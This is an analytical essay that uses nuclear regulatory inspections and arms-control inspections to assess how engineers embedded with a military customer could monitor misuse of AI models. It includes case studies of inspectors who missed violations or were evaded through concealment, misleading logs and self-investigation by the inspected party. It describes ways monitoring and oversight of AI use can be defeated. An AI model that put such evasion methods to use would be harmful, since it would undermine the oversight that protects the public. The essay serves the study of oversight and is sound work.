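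Experience had the opposite effect from familiarity. Teams recorded more violations the longer their members had worked at the auditing company, although each extra year added less than the one before. Among teams whose members were all about 30 or younger, the estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would record roughly a quarter more violations than a team of newcomers. Managers told the researchers that auditors learn tricks with experience, such as how to tell that a factory uses child workers when no children are there on the day. The company's training courses, which covered national labour laws and the signs of a falsified payroll, also helped.

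Together, these findings favour monitors with long experience of the work and a short history with the customer. For an AI company, this would mean keeping its monitors in the job for years but moving them between offices. The NRC gave more weight to local knowledge when it recently decided to let resident inspectors stay at one plant for up to ten years.

The argument for local knowledge is good, though the evidence for it is less direct. Bardach and Kagan, whose work on government inspectors Short and colleagues drew on, described new inspectors who cited every violation because they knew too little about the industry to judge which ones were dangerous. Experienced inspectors can leave out the trivial ones. This lowers the number of recorded violations, so good judgement can look like leniency in a study that counts them.

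The factory study may also understate how much familiarity would help a vendor engineer. It counted only violations that auditors interpret the same way everywhere, such as a blocked exit, which a stranger can recognise as easily as a regular visitor. To recognise an improper phone-location search, an engineer must know the unit's normal work, and one who rotates every few months may never learn it.

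Pairing a long-serving engineer with a newcomer might provide both local knowledge and a fresh view. The factory study can't show whether newcomers on mixed teams made up for their colleagues' familiarity with the site, because it counted a team as returning if even one member had been there before.

Auditors also depended on what workers would tell them. All-male teams recorded fewer violations than teams that included women. In interviews, auditors explained that most workers were women and most managers were men, and that female workers spoke more openly to female auditors. An engineer also needs people to talk freely. A junior analyst might mention a troubling search to an engineer over lunch but not in a meeting with the head of the unit. That kind of conversation requires some familiarity, which could also make the engineer reluctant to report the analyst's colleagues.

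### How much inspectors differ

Two honest inspectors can examine the same plant and record different violations. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, studied this problem with data from more than a thousand NRC inspections. Most inspection statistics count recorded violations, and a low count can mean either that a plant is safe or that its inspector missed violations. Feinstein's statistical models allowed for undetected violations and for violations that lasted from one inspection to the next.

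The expected number of recorded violations equals the true number multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose two inspectors visit similar plants, and one records eight violations a year while the other records four. If the plants are alike, the second inspector is detecting half as many as the first. The true number could still be eight or eighty, so a researcher needs further assumptions to estimate how many violations both inspectors missed.

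Feinstein used the models to examine how detection rates varied between inspectors and whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants. Short and colleagues later cited this work among studies showing that government inspectors differ significantly in how they apply the rules. Researchers can use abnormal events as an outside check on nuclear inspectors because a fault that everyone missed may eventually have a visible effect, whereas an improper search of phone records may never have one. A vendor that rotated its engineers and counted each one's reports could estimate which of them noticed more, but it would learn little about uses hidden from them all.

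Groups of NRC inspectors differ widely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, compared the NRC's four regional offices in *Nuclear Power* (GAO, 2013). The figures cover 2000 to 2012, before the recent cuts in inspection. About 98% of all findings were low-level, meaning they had very low safety significance.

| | Northeast | Southeast | Midwest | West |
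|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 26 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Low-level findings per reactor | 96.8 | 57.1 | 131.2 | 153.6 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 21,600 | 16,100 | 21,100 | 18,900 |
| Low-level findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| Serious findings per reactor | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

Inspectors in the West recorded 2.7 times as many low-level findings per reactor as those in the Southeast. NRC officials suggested several reasons, and GAO checked them. Inspectors in the West spent more hours per reactor, but they also recorded more than twice as many findings per hour. The officials thought older reactors might have more faults, but the reactors in the Southeast were older on average. After adjusting for the number of reactors, the time spent under extra oversight was similar across the regions.

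Ownership may explain part of the gap. In the Southeast, 94% of reactors belonged to companies that ran several plants and could apply lessons from one to the others, compared with 24% in the West. NRC staff, including some resident inspectors in the western region, also told GAO that their office pursued low-level findings more aggressively. Managers disagreed about when a fault was more than minor, and an inspector could record several related faults as one finding or as many.

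The NRC then had staff from headquarters and all four regions judge the same sample problems, which ruled out differences between plants as an explanation. According to GAO, the agency's December 2014 analysis confirmed that the regions were applying some of its guidance differently. An agency official said in the NRC's *Improving Our Aim for Consistent Reactor Oversight* (2015) that staff had found no connection between inspectors' experience and the regional differences, and had pointed to training that the regions had not shared widely and guidance that needed clarification. The inconsistency lasted longer because the agency's yearly reviews had concentrated on serious problems.

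These inspectors had a detailed manual, formal training and supervisors who reviewed their work. Embedded monitors would probably vary more in their judgements, because they would have to apply words such as "deliberate" and "unconstrained", which lawyers already interpret in different ways. A vendor could measure this variation cheaply, and without classified material, by giving all its monitors the same thirty invented requests and comparing their answers. This would test whether the monitors agree when they have all the facts on paper, but not whether they could obtain those facts inside a military office.

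Serious findings varied much less between most of the regions. NRC officials told GAO that these cases receive more review, with headquarters staff joining the discussion and approving any enforcement action. Serious faults may also be easier to agree on. If the extra review explains the smaller variation, a vendor could make its monitors more consistent by sending doubtful cases to a single panel of cleared lawyers and engineers. The customer would have to let the panel see the details.

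### Inspecting a powerful organisation

Inspectors may avoid a powerful organisation because a dispute with it would be too burdensome, even if they neither like it nor take its money. Gordon and Hafer (2005), in *Flexing Muscle*, argued that companies use political spending to show regulators that they are willing to fight. An agency that expects a long political battle over each finding may put its effort into other companies. Gordon and Hafer therefore predicted that large donors would break more rules than small ones but receive less scrutiny.

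Gordon and Hafer tested the prediction with NRC inspection data on 63 privately operated nuclear plants and data on their parent companies' political spending, and found strong evidence for it. They found weaker support for a second prediction, that companies cut their political spending when they have problems the public can see. Companies chose how much to spend, so some other feature of the big donors could explain part of the pattern. But a regulator that followed only the evidence of violations would have inspected the big donors' plants more, not less.

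Other vendors saw how the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic hurt that company, so the Pentagon doesn't need donations to show that it will fight. Even without another threat from the Pentagon, a vendor might tell its engineers to raise only the clearest violations, or might not ask for access to the most sensitive offices.

A later study, Heitz (2020), examined inspection and punishment separately under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. It compared companies that had backed the narrow winner of a close election, and so gained a political connection, with companies that had backed the narrow loser. Chance plays a large part in very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. They had similar emissions, and the Environmental Protection Agency investigated them equally often. But the connected companies faced less enforcement and lower penalties, especially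 when their politicians could influence the regulator.

In the nuclear study, political power reduced scrutiny, while in the air-pollution study, inspectors investigated as usual and political power affected what happened afterwards. Engineers monitoring a project with strong political support could face either effect. A vendor that counted only the problems its engineers reported would miss the second, because the engineers would still be reporting problems and the customer would be ignoring them.

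## Case reports from nuclear plants with resident inspectors

Official inquiries into American nuclear plants can show how an inspector sees a violation and lets it pass, whereas statistics can show only that inspectors miss violations. The inquiries can do this because investigators interviewed the inspectors and read the documents they had received. The resident inspectors in these cases had an office at the plant, a legal right to enter most of it and no commercial reason to please its owner, so they started from a stronger position than an embedded monitor would.

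### Millstone

Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut, shut down every 18 months for refuelling. Workers moved the hot used fuel rods into a deep pool of water with its own cooling system. The plant's safety analysis, which set out how its owner, Northeast Utilities, had promised to run it, assumed that workers would normally move about a third of the rods. According to Time, they routinely moved all of them, sometimes 65 hours after shutdown instead of the required 250. This saved the company about two weeks per refuelling, and replacement power cost $500,000 for each day the reactor was shut down.

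George Galatis, an engineer at the company, noticed the problem in March 1992 while ordering a part for the cooling system. The plant was putting nearly three times as much heat into the pool as its engineers had analysed. Galatis's managers denied the problem for 18 months, although the consultants they hired agreed with him. He went to the NRC in April 1994, and in August 1995 he and a citizens' group petitioned it to suspend the plant's licence.

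Safety reports that Galatis found showed that NRC inspectors at the site had known since at least 1987 that the plant was moving all its fuel. The agency's inspector general concluded that staff knew about this but did not know that it conflicted with the safety analysis. Shirley Ann Jackson, who chaired the NRC, told a senator that the investigators had found no evidence of a conspiracy with the owner to cover up the practice.

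A congressman's letter to the NRC gave more detail from the inspector general's report. The residents were unfamiliar with the relevant sections of the safety analysis and had received no briefing specific to the plant. Inspectors often assumed that the practice was authorised because they had seen it at other plants.

The inspectors completed the first two of a monitor's five steps, access and noticing, but failed at recognition. Their assumption was understandable because the NRC considered the practice common, and safe wherever the cooling system could handle the heat. An engineer who had seen three offices run phone-location searches with a lawyer's approval could easily make the same mistake and assume that a fourth office had approval too.

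Reporting also failed. According to Time, an NRC official at headquarters learned in June 1993 that the practice was a problem and did not tell his superiors. Galatis alleged that on-site and regional officials ignored him when he raised it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *By-the-Book NRC Chief Starts to Shake Up Old-Boy Agency*.

On 9 November 1995, after reviewing changes to the plant's equipment and procedures, the NRC gave it permission to move all its fuel (Taylor, 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*). The practice could therefore be acceptable, and the violation was doing it without the necessary analysis. The NRC later found that the company had acted "in careless disregard" of its requirements and had twice given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information.

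Inspectors found much more once the complaint became public. Resident and visiting inspectors examined all three Millstone reactors between October 1995 and December 1996, and the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* proposed $2.1 million in penalties. The inspectors had the same legal access as before, but more staff, clearer instructions and a reason to doubt what the company told them. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1997) found that the NRC had let safety problems persist at some plants partly because it relied heavily on owners' promises to fix them.

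### Davis-Besse

The cooling water in reactors like the one at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. When the water leaks, it turns to steam and leaves acid crystals behind. Dry crystals do little harm, but wet acid can corrode ordinary steel at about four inches a year.

On 5 March 2002, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor, when it tipped to one side. Acid had dissolved the more than six inches of steel that should have held it in place, leaving a hole of 20 to 30 square inches. At the bottom of the hole, only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

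The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* examined why the agency had missed it. Nobody could see the hole while the reactor was running, but there had been signs of a leak for more than three years:

- Workers cleaned acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times between November 1998 and February 2002.
- Filters in the radiation monitors, which used to last a month, sometimes clogged within a day. From May 1999 they also collected a reddish-brown dust, which a laboratory identified as rust, probably from a very small steam leak.
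- Plant staff found acid on the reactor's lid during refuelling in 1996, 1998 and 2000.

The resident inspectors knew about the coolers and the filters. They discussed the leakage in five consecutive inspection reports in 1999, and their supervisor recorded its symptoms in a logbook for about three years.

In spring 2000, plant staff filed a condition report, the form they use to record faults, about red-brown acid leaking from openings around the lid. They estimated the amount at 15 gallons and attached photographs. GAO later published a picture of the rust and acid "as Shown to Resident Inspector" during that spring's shutdown.

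The senior resident told the task force that he remembered an insignificant quantity of white crystals and was not certain which condition report he had read. The year before, he had inspected the plant's response to acid damage on a valve and thought its corrosion control programme was good, so he expected the staff to deal with the acid on the lid. He did not investigate further or tell his supervisor.

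The task force concluded that the residents had been in "a unique position" to work out what was happening. Nobody at the NRC put the facts together, although the residents knew most, if not all, of the relevant ones: nobody could trace the leak, steel was rusting somewhere, and acid kept appearing on the lid. The plant blamed leaking joints above the lid, but its own staff had checked those joints in 1999 and found no leaks.

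The photograph probably looks more obvious in hindsight than it did at the time. A typical plant produces thousands of condition reports a year, and the leak was below the legal limit. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had training in this kind of corrosion. For about a year from November 1998, the site had only one resident inspector. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting it in 1999, while similar sites in the region averaged 2,558. Managers considered Davis-Besse a good plant and focused on others that were in trouble.

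The senior resident did not report the danger because he did not recognise it. Embedded monitors could miss a surveillance programme in a similar way. One engineer might hear that a unit had bought location data, another might help it match phones to names, and a third might see a list of addresses in Ohio. Each might reasonably think their piece too minor to report. Someone would have to collect these fragments, but compartments are meant to prevent that.

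Workers were examining the nozzles in 2002 because NRC headquarters had asked plants to look for a type of crack discovered the year before at another plant, Oconee. The resident inspectors could not have made that request. An AI company could similarly warn all its engineers about a misuse found in one office, if secrecy rules allowed it.

The NRC could have found the hole a little earlier. It had recommended that plants at high risk finish their checks by 31 December 2001, but FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant refuelled in the spring. NRC staff began preparing an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February with extra precautions. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that the inspector general had concluded that staff allowed the delay largely because of the financial effect on the company.

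Meserve (2003) replied for the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that one of the five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The dispute is hard to settle because, as the task force found, the agency's letter approving the February date did not explain its reasoning in detail. Staff told the task force that the decision rested on the precautions and the short extra running time. They had considered the risk of a nozzle failing, but not the risk that acid was dissolving the lid.

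They also had poor information. FirstEnergy acknowledged that some acid remained on the lid, but its presentations omitted the large red-brown deposits visible in its own videotapes. The task force thought the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner with fuller information.

The fifth step, getting a dangerous activity stopped in time, was therefore difficult even for a regulator that could shut down the plant. It would be harder for an AI company whose published remedy is to end a contract it wants to keep.

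### Peach Bottom

In March 2007, a former security manager at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania gave its resident inspectors a letter about the guards, who worked for Wackenhut, a contractor hired by the plant's owner, Exelon. He wrote that the guards were exhausted by overtime and 12-hour shifts, and that they napped on duty while colleagues woke them to answer radio checks. He suggested putting cameras in the guard towers and in the ready room, where guards waited between duties.

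The residents had little chance of seeing this themselves. The ready room was locked, and a filing cabinet blocked the view into it. A supervisor visiting a tower had to knock, which would wake anyone asleep inside. The letter solved this problem, which the legal right to enter had not, by showing the NRC where to look and how the guards avoided discovery.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General investigated how the agency handled the letter. Regional staff had decided that it raised no immediate safety issue, partly because they had not been able to confirm earlier complaints about the guards. One engineer questioned how often the NRC should review the same unsubstantiated allegations. On 30 April, the regional office asked Exelon to investigate.

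The NRC later explained that a plant's owner is responsible for safety and security and has ready access to the plant's staff and records. This is a sensible reason to refer many complaints to the owner, but two of the three concerns here were about Exelon's own managers, and under NRC guidance such complaints should not go to the owner. The region also left out the warning about radio checks and the suggestion to watch the ready room. NRC security inspectors were at Peach Bottom that week, but nobody asked them to look into the letter.

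Exelon's two investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team later caught on video. They never visited the ready room and reported that they could not substantiate the concerns. An NRC inspector who reviewed their reply thought random radio checks were the only feasible way to catch a sleeping guard, although the letter had explained how the guards got around them. The NRC's regional office called the plant to ask how the checks worked and closed the case in August.

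A guard named Kerry Beal exposed the problem. He reported it to his supervisor in February, and his supervisors told him to be a team player, according to *Whistleblower Demands NRC Commission Conducts Investigation of Security Violations*, a statement from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Between March and August, Beal filmed a total of ten inattentive guards on four occasions. A television reporter called the NRC about the video on 10 September. Regional staff met that day and treated the matter as potentially significant, though the reporter had given them less detail than the letter had. Resident inspectors soon began unannounced checks by day and night.

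An NRC inspection team confirmed that guards had been inattentive but concluded that this had not significantly weakened the plant's security. A regional director doubted that a more thorough inquiry in the spring would have succeeded, because the guards still denied everything when the NRC team interviewed them after the video. Those denials are a good reason not to rely on interviews, but the security manager had suggested cameras. He also told the inspector general that he would have named witnesses if the NRC had called him, which it had not done because his letter asked it not to.

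Reporting failed even though the information reached the right agency, because the agency asked the accused organisation to investigate itself. An AI company might have to do the same. If an engineer reported a suspicious search, the company could not enter other offices or question the analysts without permission, so it might have to ask the Pentagon whether the search was lawful and accept the answer. The engineer also could not secretly film the evidence, as Beal did, because filming a screen in a classified office would probably be a crime.

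The NRC (2007) told Congress that resident inspectors at all plants were now making random, unannounced visits to guard posts, including on weekends. This improved their chance of noticing problems, although a guard in a tower could still hear them coming.

### Watts Bar

On 11 November 2015, staff at Watts Bar, a Tennessee plant owned by the federal Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), were restarting a reactor after maintenance. Managers coordinating the work wanted the control room to keep heating the reactor while the system that drains off surplus water was out of use, according to Exchange Monitor, a trade publication. Water then rose uncontrollably in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the reactor's pressure.

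The operators broke plant procedures and did not properly record their actions, and shift managers failed to check the log. An inspector who relied on the log might have seen nothing wrong. *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant*, a letter from the NRC to TVA, says the agency learned of the event late that month and immediately began an inspection. NRC investigators later examined whether employees had deliberately given the agency incomplete and inaccurate information.

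The NRC recorded that TVA denied several of the apparent violations and maintained that its staff had been "forthright". After more than four years of inspections, interviews and formal conferences, the NRC cited TVA for five violations, including giving the agency incomplete or inaccurate information. It also cited three individuals and fined TVA nearly $1 million, according to the NRC announcement reposted by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

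Inspectors can therefore uncover misleading statements if they keep asking questions and have an agency's support. The announcement credits inspections and interviews in general, so the case is stronger evidence for the effectiveness of the NRC as a whole than for that of its resident inspectors. The penalties came years after the unsafe startup, so they could not have prevented it, though they may have discouraged another.

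A vendor that ran its own servers could keep a complete log of prompts, but it would still need the customer's staff to explain them. The NRC can punish a company that gives it false answers, while a vendor would need a contract term that penalised the customer for misleading its engineers.

### Successes and missing cases

Davis-Besse also had a small success. In December 1998, workers looking for leaks found one at valve MU-1A. They had not planned to remove the valve's insulation to check for acid corrosion, even though acid had recently damaged another valve at the plant. An NRC inspector questioned this, so they removed the insulation and found a second leak, which extended around three quarters of a joint. They repaired both leaks.

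All five steps worked, and the inspector only had to know a little about a recent fault and ask a question. But in its inspection report, the NRC praised the plant for its efforts, and the summary left out the inspector's part in them. The NRC task force described the episode only because it was investigating a much larger failure at the same plant.

Inquiries cover failures that someone eventually detects, especially the serious ones. Jackson complained to Time, "When we catch problems, it never makes the papers". Suppose a hundred plants each develop one serious fault. Residents catch ninety early and miss ten, and three of those ten lead to official inquiries. Someone who reads the inquiries sees three failures and no successes. That reader would see the same thing if residents had caught only ten faults and missed ninety, and three of the ninety had led to inquiries.

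Violations that inspectors deter are hard to count, because a manager who decides against a forbidden shortcut in case a resident inspector walks in has no reason to record the decision. Inquiries also miss some violations because nobody detects them. Researchers can therefore use case reports to study how inspectors fail, but not to estimate how often they do.

Routine inspection records partly correct this bias. GAO figures on differences between NRC regions imply that NRC staff recorded nearly 11,000 low-level findings at 104 reactors between 2000 and 2012. Visiting inspectors made many of these findings, but the total shows that inspectors regularly find faults that never become news.

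Another way to reduce the bias is to choose the plants before anything goes wrong. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, followed ten plants from November 1996 to January 1998 and recorded how their owners and staff found problems. Workers discovered some of the more than 200 problems reported in a year, NRC inspectors discovered others, and some became obvious when equipment broke. The plants' internal auditors found none. This method still misses problems that nobody reported, but it counts NRC inspectors' ordinary successes, which inquiries tend to leave out.

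Workers made the decisive complaints at Millstone and Peach Bottom. An embedded monitor may likewise depend on tips from worried analysts, who would need some protection against retaliation.

Case reports about embedded monitors would probably be even less complete. The NRC published its Davis-Besse inquiry, including criticism of its own staff, and the public could compare it with the inspector general's findings and the commissioners' reply. An inquiry into AI use on a classified network might be classified too, so the public might not hear about the monitors' failures or successes.

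## Case reports of inspectors inside secret weapons and nuclear sites

A state with military secrets hides a great deal from foreign inspectors, often lawfully, whereas an American power company has no right to hide its reactor from the NRC. The state's own guards also control access to its sites. International inspectors have worked under these conditions in Iraq, North Korea, the Soviet Union, Iran and Russian-occupied Ukraine. An embedded monitor inside a classified customer would face similar limits, although the inspectors worked for governments or the IAEA and had no product to sell to the host.

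### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and declared its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Until 1991 the Agency knew only what it learned from two inspections there each year, according to Thome (1992), a former member of the Agency's Iraq team. The declared facilities included two research reactors and a small fuel workshop.

PNNL, an American government laboratory, has published the recollections of a participant in the later inspections of Tuwaitha, in Iraq. The participant remembered that escorts had taken the earlier inspectors to only two or three facilities on a much larger site. Earth banks, which the participant estimated were 30 to 40 metres high, blocked the view of the rest. Iraq had an ordinary military reason for the banks, because Israel had bombed a reactor there in 1981.

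On 27 November 1990, the Agency announced that its inspectors could account for all the material under safeguards in Iraq, as a British minister told Parliament a week later (Hansard, 1990). The announcement was probably correct. The inspectors had checked whether any declared material was missing, but Iraq was pursuing a bomb mainly with equipment and material it had never declared, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at sites the inspectors had never visited.

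A vendor could make the same mistake with its own engineers' reports. Engineers who work in three compartments can honestly report finding nothing wrong there, and the vendor might then cite their reports as evidence that the customer is keeping to the contract everywhere.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons programme and sent the International Atomic Energy Agency to find and remove what was there. Iraq's declaration of 27 April 1991 covered only the nuclear material it had already declared before the war, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The second inspection team then traced uranium enrichment equipment to military camps, where guards refused several times to let the inspectors in. Once, while guards held them at the front gate, a convoy tried to take the equipment out the back. The inspectors photographed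 the convoy, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots.

Iraq needed trucks to hide this equipment, and trucks are hard to conceal from someone standing outside, but an analyst can hide a phone-location search from a visiting engineer by closing a window on the screen.

The inspectors eventually reconstructed most of the programme. The Acronym Institute recorded their finding that Iraq had made major progress on a weapon but still had significant obstacles. By December 1998, they had no major nuclear disarmament questions left. They could search undeclared sites, and Iraq faced economic sanctions and the threat of attack if it resisted. No state had accepted inspection on such terms voluntarily, and Iraq did so only after a military defeat.

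The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors in other countries some of this wider access. The IAEA later argued that Iraq could not have developed most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha if inspectors had held such powers earlier. This is plausible for Tuwaitha, because inspectors were already on the site and could have asked to see the building next door. But to find a secret plant elsewhere, they would first have needed to know where to look. So the IAEA gave as much weight to information, including published sources and tips from other governments, as to access. A vendor could also use outside information, such as a public notice that an agency has bought location data, to decide which offices to ask about.

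### North Korea

In its first declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, at a plant called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste from the process. If both came from the same batch of fuel, their composition should have matched. From July 1992, the IAEA found that the samples did not fit the declaration, according to its account to member states. An IAEA fact sheet explains that the mismatch suggested North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

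Past work at North Korea's plant had left physical traces that the country could not easily alter to fit its declaration, so inspectors did not need to see a violation as it happened. Records of AI use could serve a similar purpose if two parties kept them independently. A vendor might compare the computing time a customer used with the sessions in the customer's log. A large gap would suggest that some sessions were missing from the log, but it would not show what they were for.

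The Agency asked to visit two sites that seemed to hold more waste, but North Korea refused, saying they were military installations. According to an encyclopaedia article, American satellite photographs had pointed inspectors to places whose existence North Korea denied, and North Korea called the photographs fakes (*North Korean Nuclear Weapons Programs*).

A history published by the UN describes how the Agency then used every formal power it had. Its Director General, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, and the Board endorsed the demand on 25 February 1993. North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found the country in breach and reported it to the Security Council. The Council passed a resolution on 11 May by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining, but the inspectors still could not enter the two sites.

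North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it agreed to stay in the treaty and freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. The IAEA inspectors who checked the freeze worked in pairs, usually for two weeks at a time, stayed in a simple guesthouse and told the authorities each evening which facilities they would visit the next day, according to an IAEA article. One inspector remembered that the North Koreans treated them with respect. The inspectors could verify the freeze because it is hard to hide an operating reactor from people who visit it.

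The arrangement collapsed in December 2002, when North Korea disabled the Agency's seals and cameras, as the Director General told the Board in the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of the month and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009 and carried out a second test the following month.

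The first four of a monitor's five steps worked in 1992, but the inspectors' report did not prevent a weapon. It did contribute to the freeze, which stopped the declared plants from producing plutonium for about eight years, so detection probably delayed the weapon.

The Agency has since watched North Korea mainly through satellite images. In 2021 it saw signs that the Radiochemical Laboratory had operated from mid-February to early July, long enough to process a full batch of fuel, according to Global Issues' *IAEA ‘deeply troubled’ by DPRK nuclear reactor development* (2021). In a 2022 report that Hiroshima for Peace quoted, the Agency acknowledged that without access it could not confirm what was happening at the facilities. In November 2026 the Agency reported that North Korea was expanding a uranium enrichment plant, and inspectors had still not returned, according to Euronews' *North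 Korea expanding its uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026).

An AI company has no equivalent of satellite imagery for observing a classified network from outside. If a customer ran the model on its own servers and sent the company's engineers home, the company would learn nothing more about how the model was used.

### Votkinsk and Magna

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked similar enough that the Soviet Union might have passed off an SS-20 leaving the factory as an SS-25.

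From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed monitors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans lived at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The American negotiators had been particularly keen on this arrangement, according to the National Academies' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*.

The monitors at Votkinsk stayed outside the factory buildings. They could patrol the 4.7-kilometre perimeter, watch the exits, install equipment and inspect certain railcars, according to a history hosted by FAS. A duty officer and three inspectors staffed the gate on each shift, day and night. Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement, and each side kept an original copy of the monthly report (FAS, *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*), so a disagreement about what a monitor had measured would start from the same written record.

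Inspectors could easily rule out most vehicles because they were too small to hold a banned missile. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans had 28 television cameras and an infrared scanner that measured the outside of each truck or railcar, while the Soviets at Magna had four cameras and a long striped pole, which served much the same purpose as the scanner.

The Americans needed to check the contents of any railcar large enough to carry a missile without learning how the missile worked. They planned to use CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could image a missile inside its railcar. At Soviet missile bases, inspectors could also identify a missile by measuring the neutrons coming through its closed launch canister. An SS-25 had one warhead and an SS-20 had three, so their neutron patterns differed. In the summer of 1989 a special team measured known examples of both to give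 later inspectors a standard for comparison, according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

CargoScan caused the most serious dispute. Soviet engineers laid its foundations and built a railway spur and a shielding wall, and the two governments agreed on procedures in a memorandum in December 1989. American experts declared the machine ready in January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the plans to store the machine's images on magnetic tape. The American commander, Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum had already authorised all three. The Soviet officials disagreed, and delegations flew in from Moscow and Washington, according to FAS.

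In March an SS-25 left the plant without a scan. Lifflander (2015) recounted the "Votkinsk missile crisis" in The Moscow Times and called this a rare low point in carrying out the treaty. The objection about tapes was reasonable, because American experts could have studied stored images of a modern Soviet missile for purposes unrelated to the treaty. But the Soviets had signed the memorandum only three months earlier, and the Americans could not rule out a banned missile in any railcar that went unscanned.

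Monitoring continued despite the dispute until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. One reason was that monitors reported problems to their governments, which could raise them at a joint commission in Geneva. Another was that each country was both host and inspector. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often discussed how the Americans were treating Soviet monitors at Magna, Utah, and American commanders flew there to see for themselves. If the Soviet Union had shut the American monitors out of Votkinsk, it would have risked losing its own post at Magna and perhaps the treaty.

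The monitors also had the narrow task of establishing whether a banned type of missile was leaving one factory, regardless of how the Soviet Union intended to use it. They did not need to know where an SS-25 was going or who would command it, so the Soviet Union could keep those secrets.

This narrowness also reduced the risk that friendship would bias the monitors. The Moscow Times (2012) described lasting friendships and even marriages between monitors and hosts after the Soviet Defence Ministry hired young language graduates to work with the Americans. The scanner at Votkinsk gave the same measurement whoever was on duty, although a sympathetic monitor could still have ignored it. But a vendor engineer married to one of the customer's staff would be a poor judge of whether an analyst's search was "deliberate" surveillance.

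The monitors could not have detected a secret missile factory elsewhere. American negotiators accepted this because missiles are large, and satellites and other parts of the treaty gave some chance of finding them.

### Iran

Iran restricted inspectors gradually before it shut most of them out. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and barred inspectors from the workshops that make its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Later that year, according to the Crisis Group, the Agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, warned the Board that Iran was not answering requests for access to monitoring equipment. He said this was damaging "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment have been.

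In June 2022 Iran removed cameras that the International Atomic Energy Agency had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, using its right to object under the designation rules. Each step left some inspection in place. An inspector who returns after a gap can count the centrifuges present, but cannot rule out that Iran moved others in the meantime. A vendor engineer monitoring AI use would have the same problem if a month of usage records were missing.

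The IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. On the same day, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month, so they first lost access because of the danger rather than because Iran refused them. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

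The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution against Iran. Inspectors did return to undamaged sites and, according to PBS, had visited each at least once by February 2026. Further American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped this work, and the Agency then inspected only the Bushehr power plant, on 1–3 June.

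Later that month, Grossi announced that inspections would go ahead, after the United States and Iran signed an outline agreement to end their war (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). By mid-November, inspectors had made only one more visit, again to Bushehr, on 12–15 September. They had still not seen the new plant at Isfahan, and the Agency did not know exactly where it was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

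The Agency estimated that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of this itself. Grossi said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) noted that the Agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. By November, the Agency had not checked it for 17 months. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles around the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

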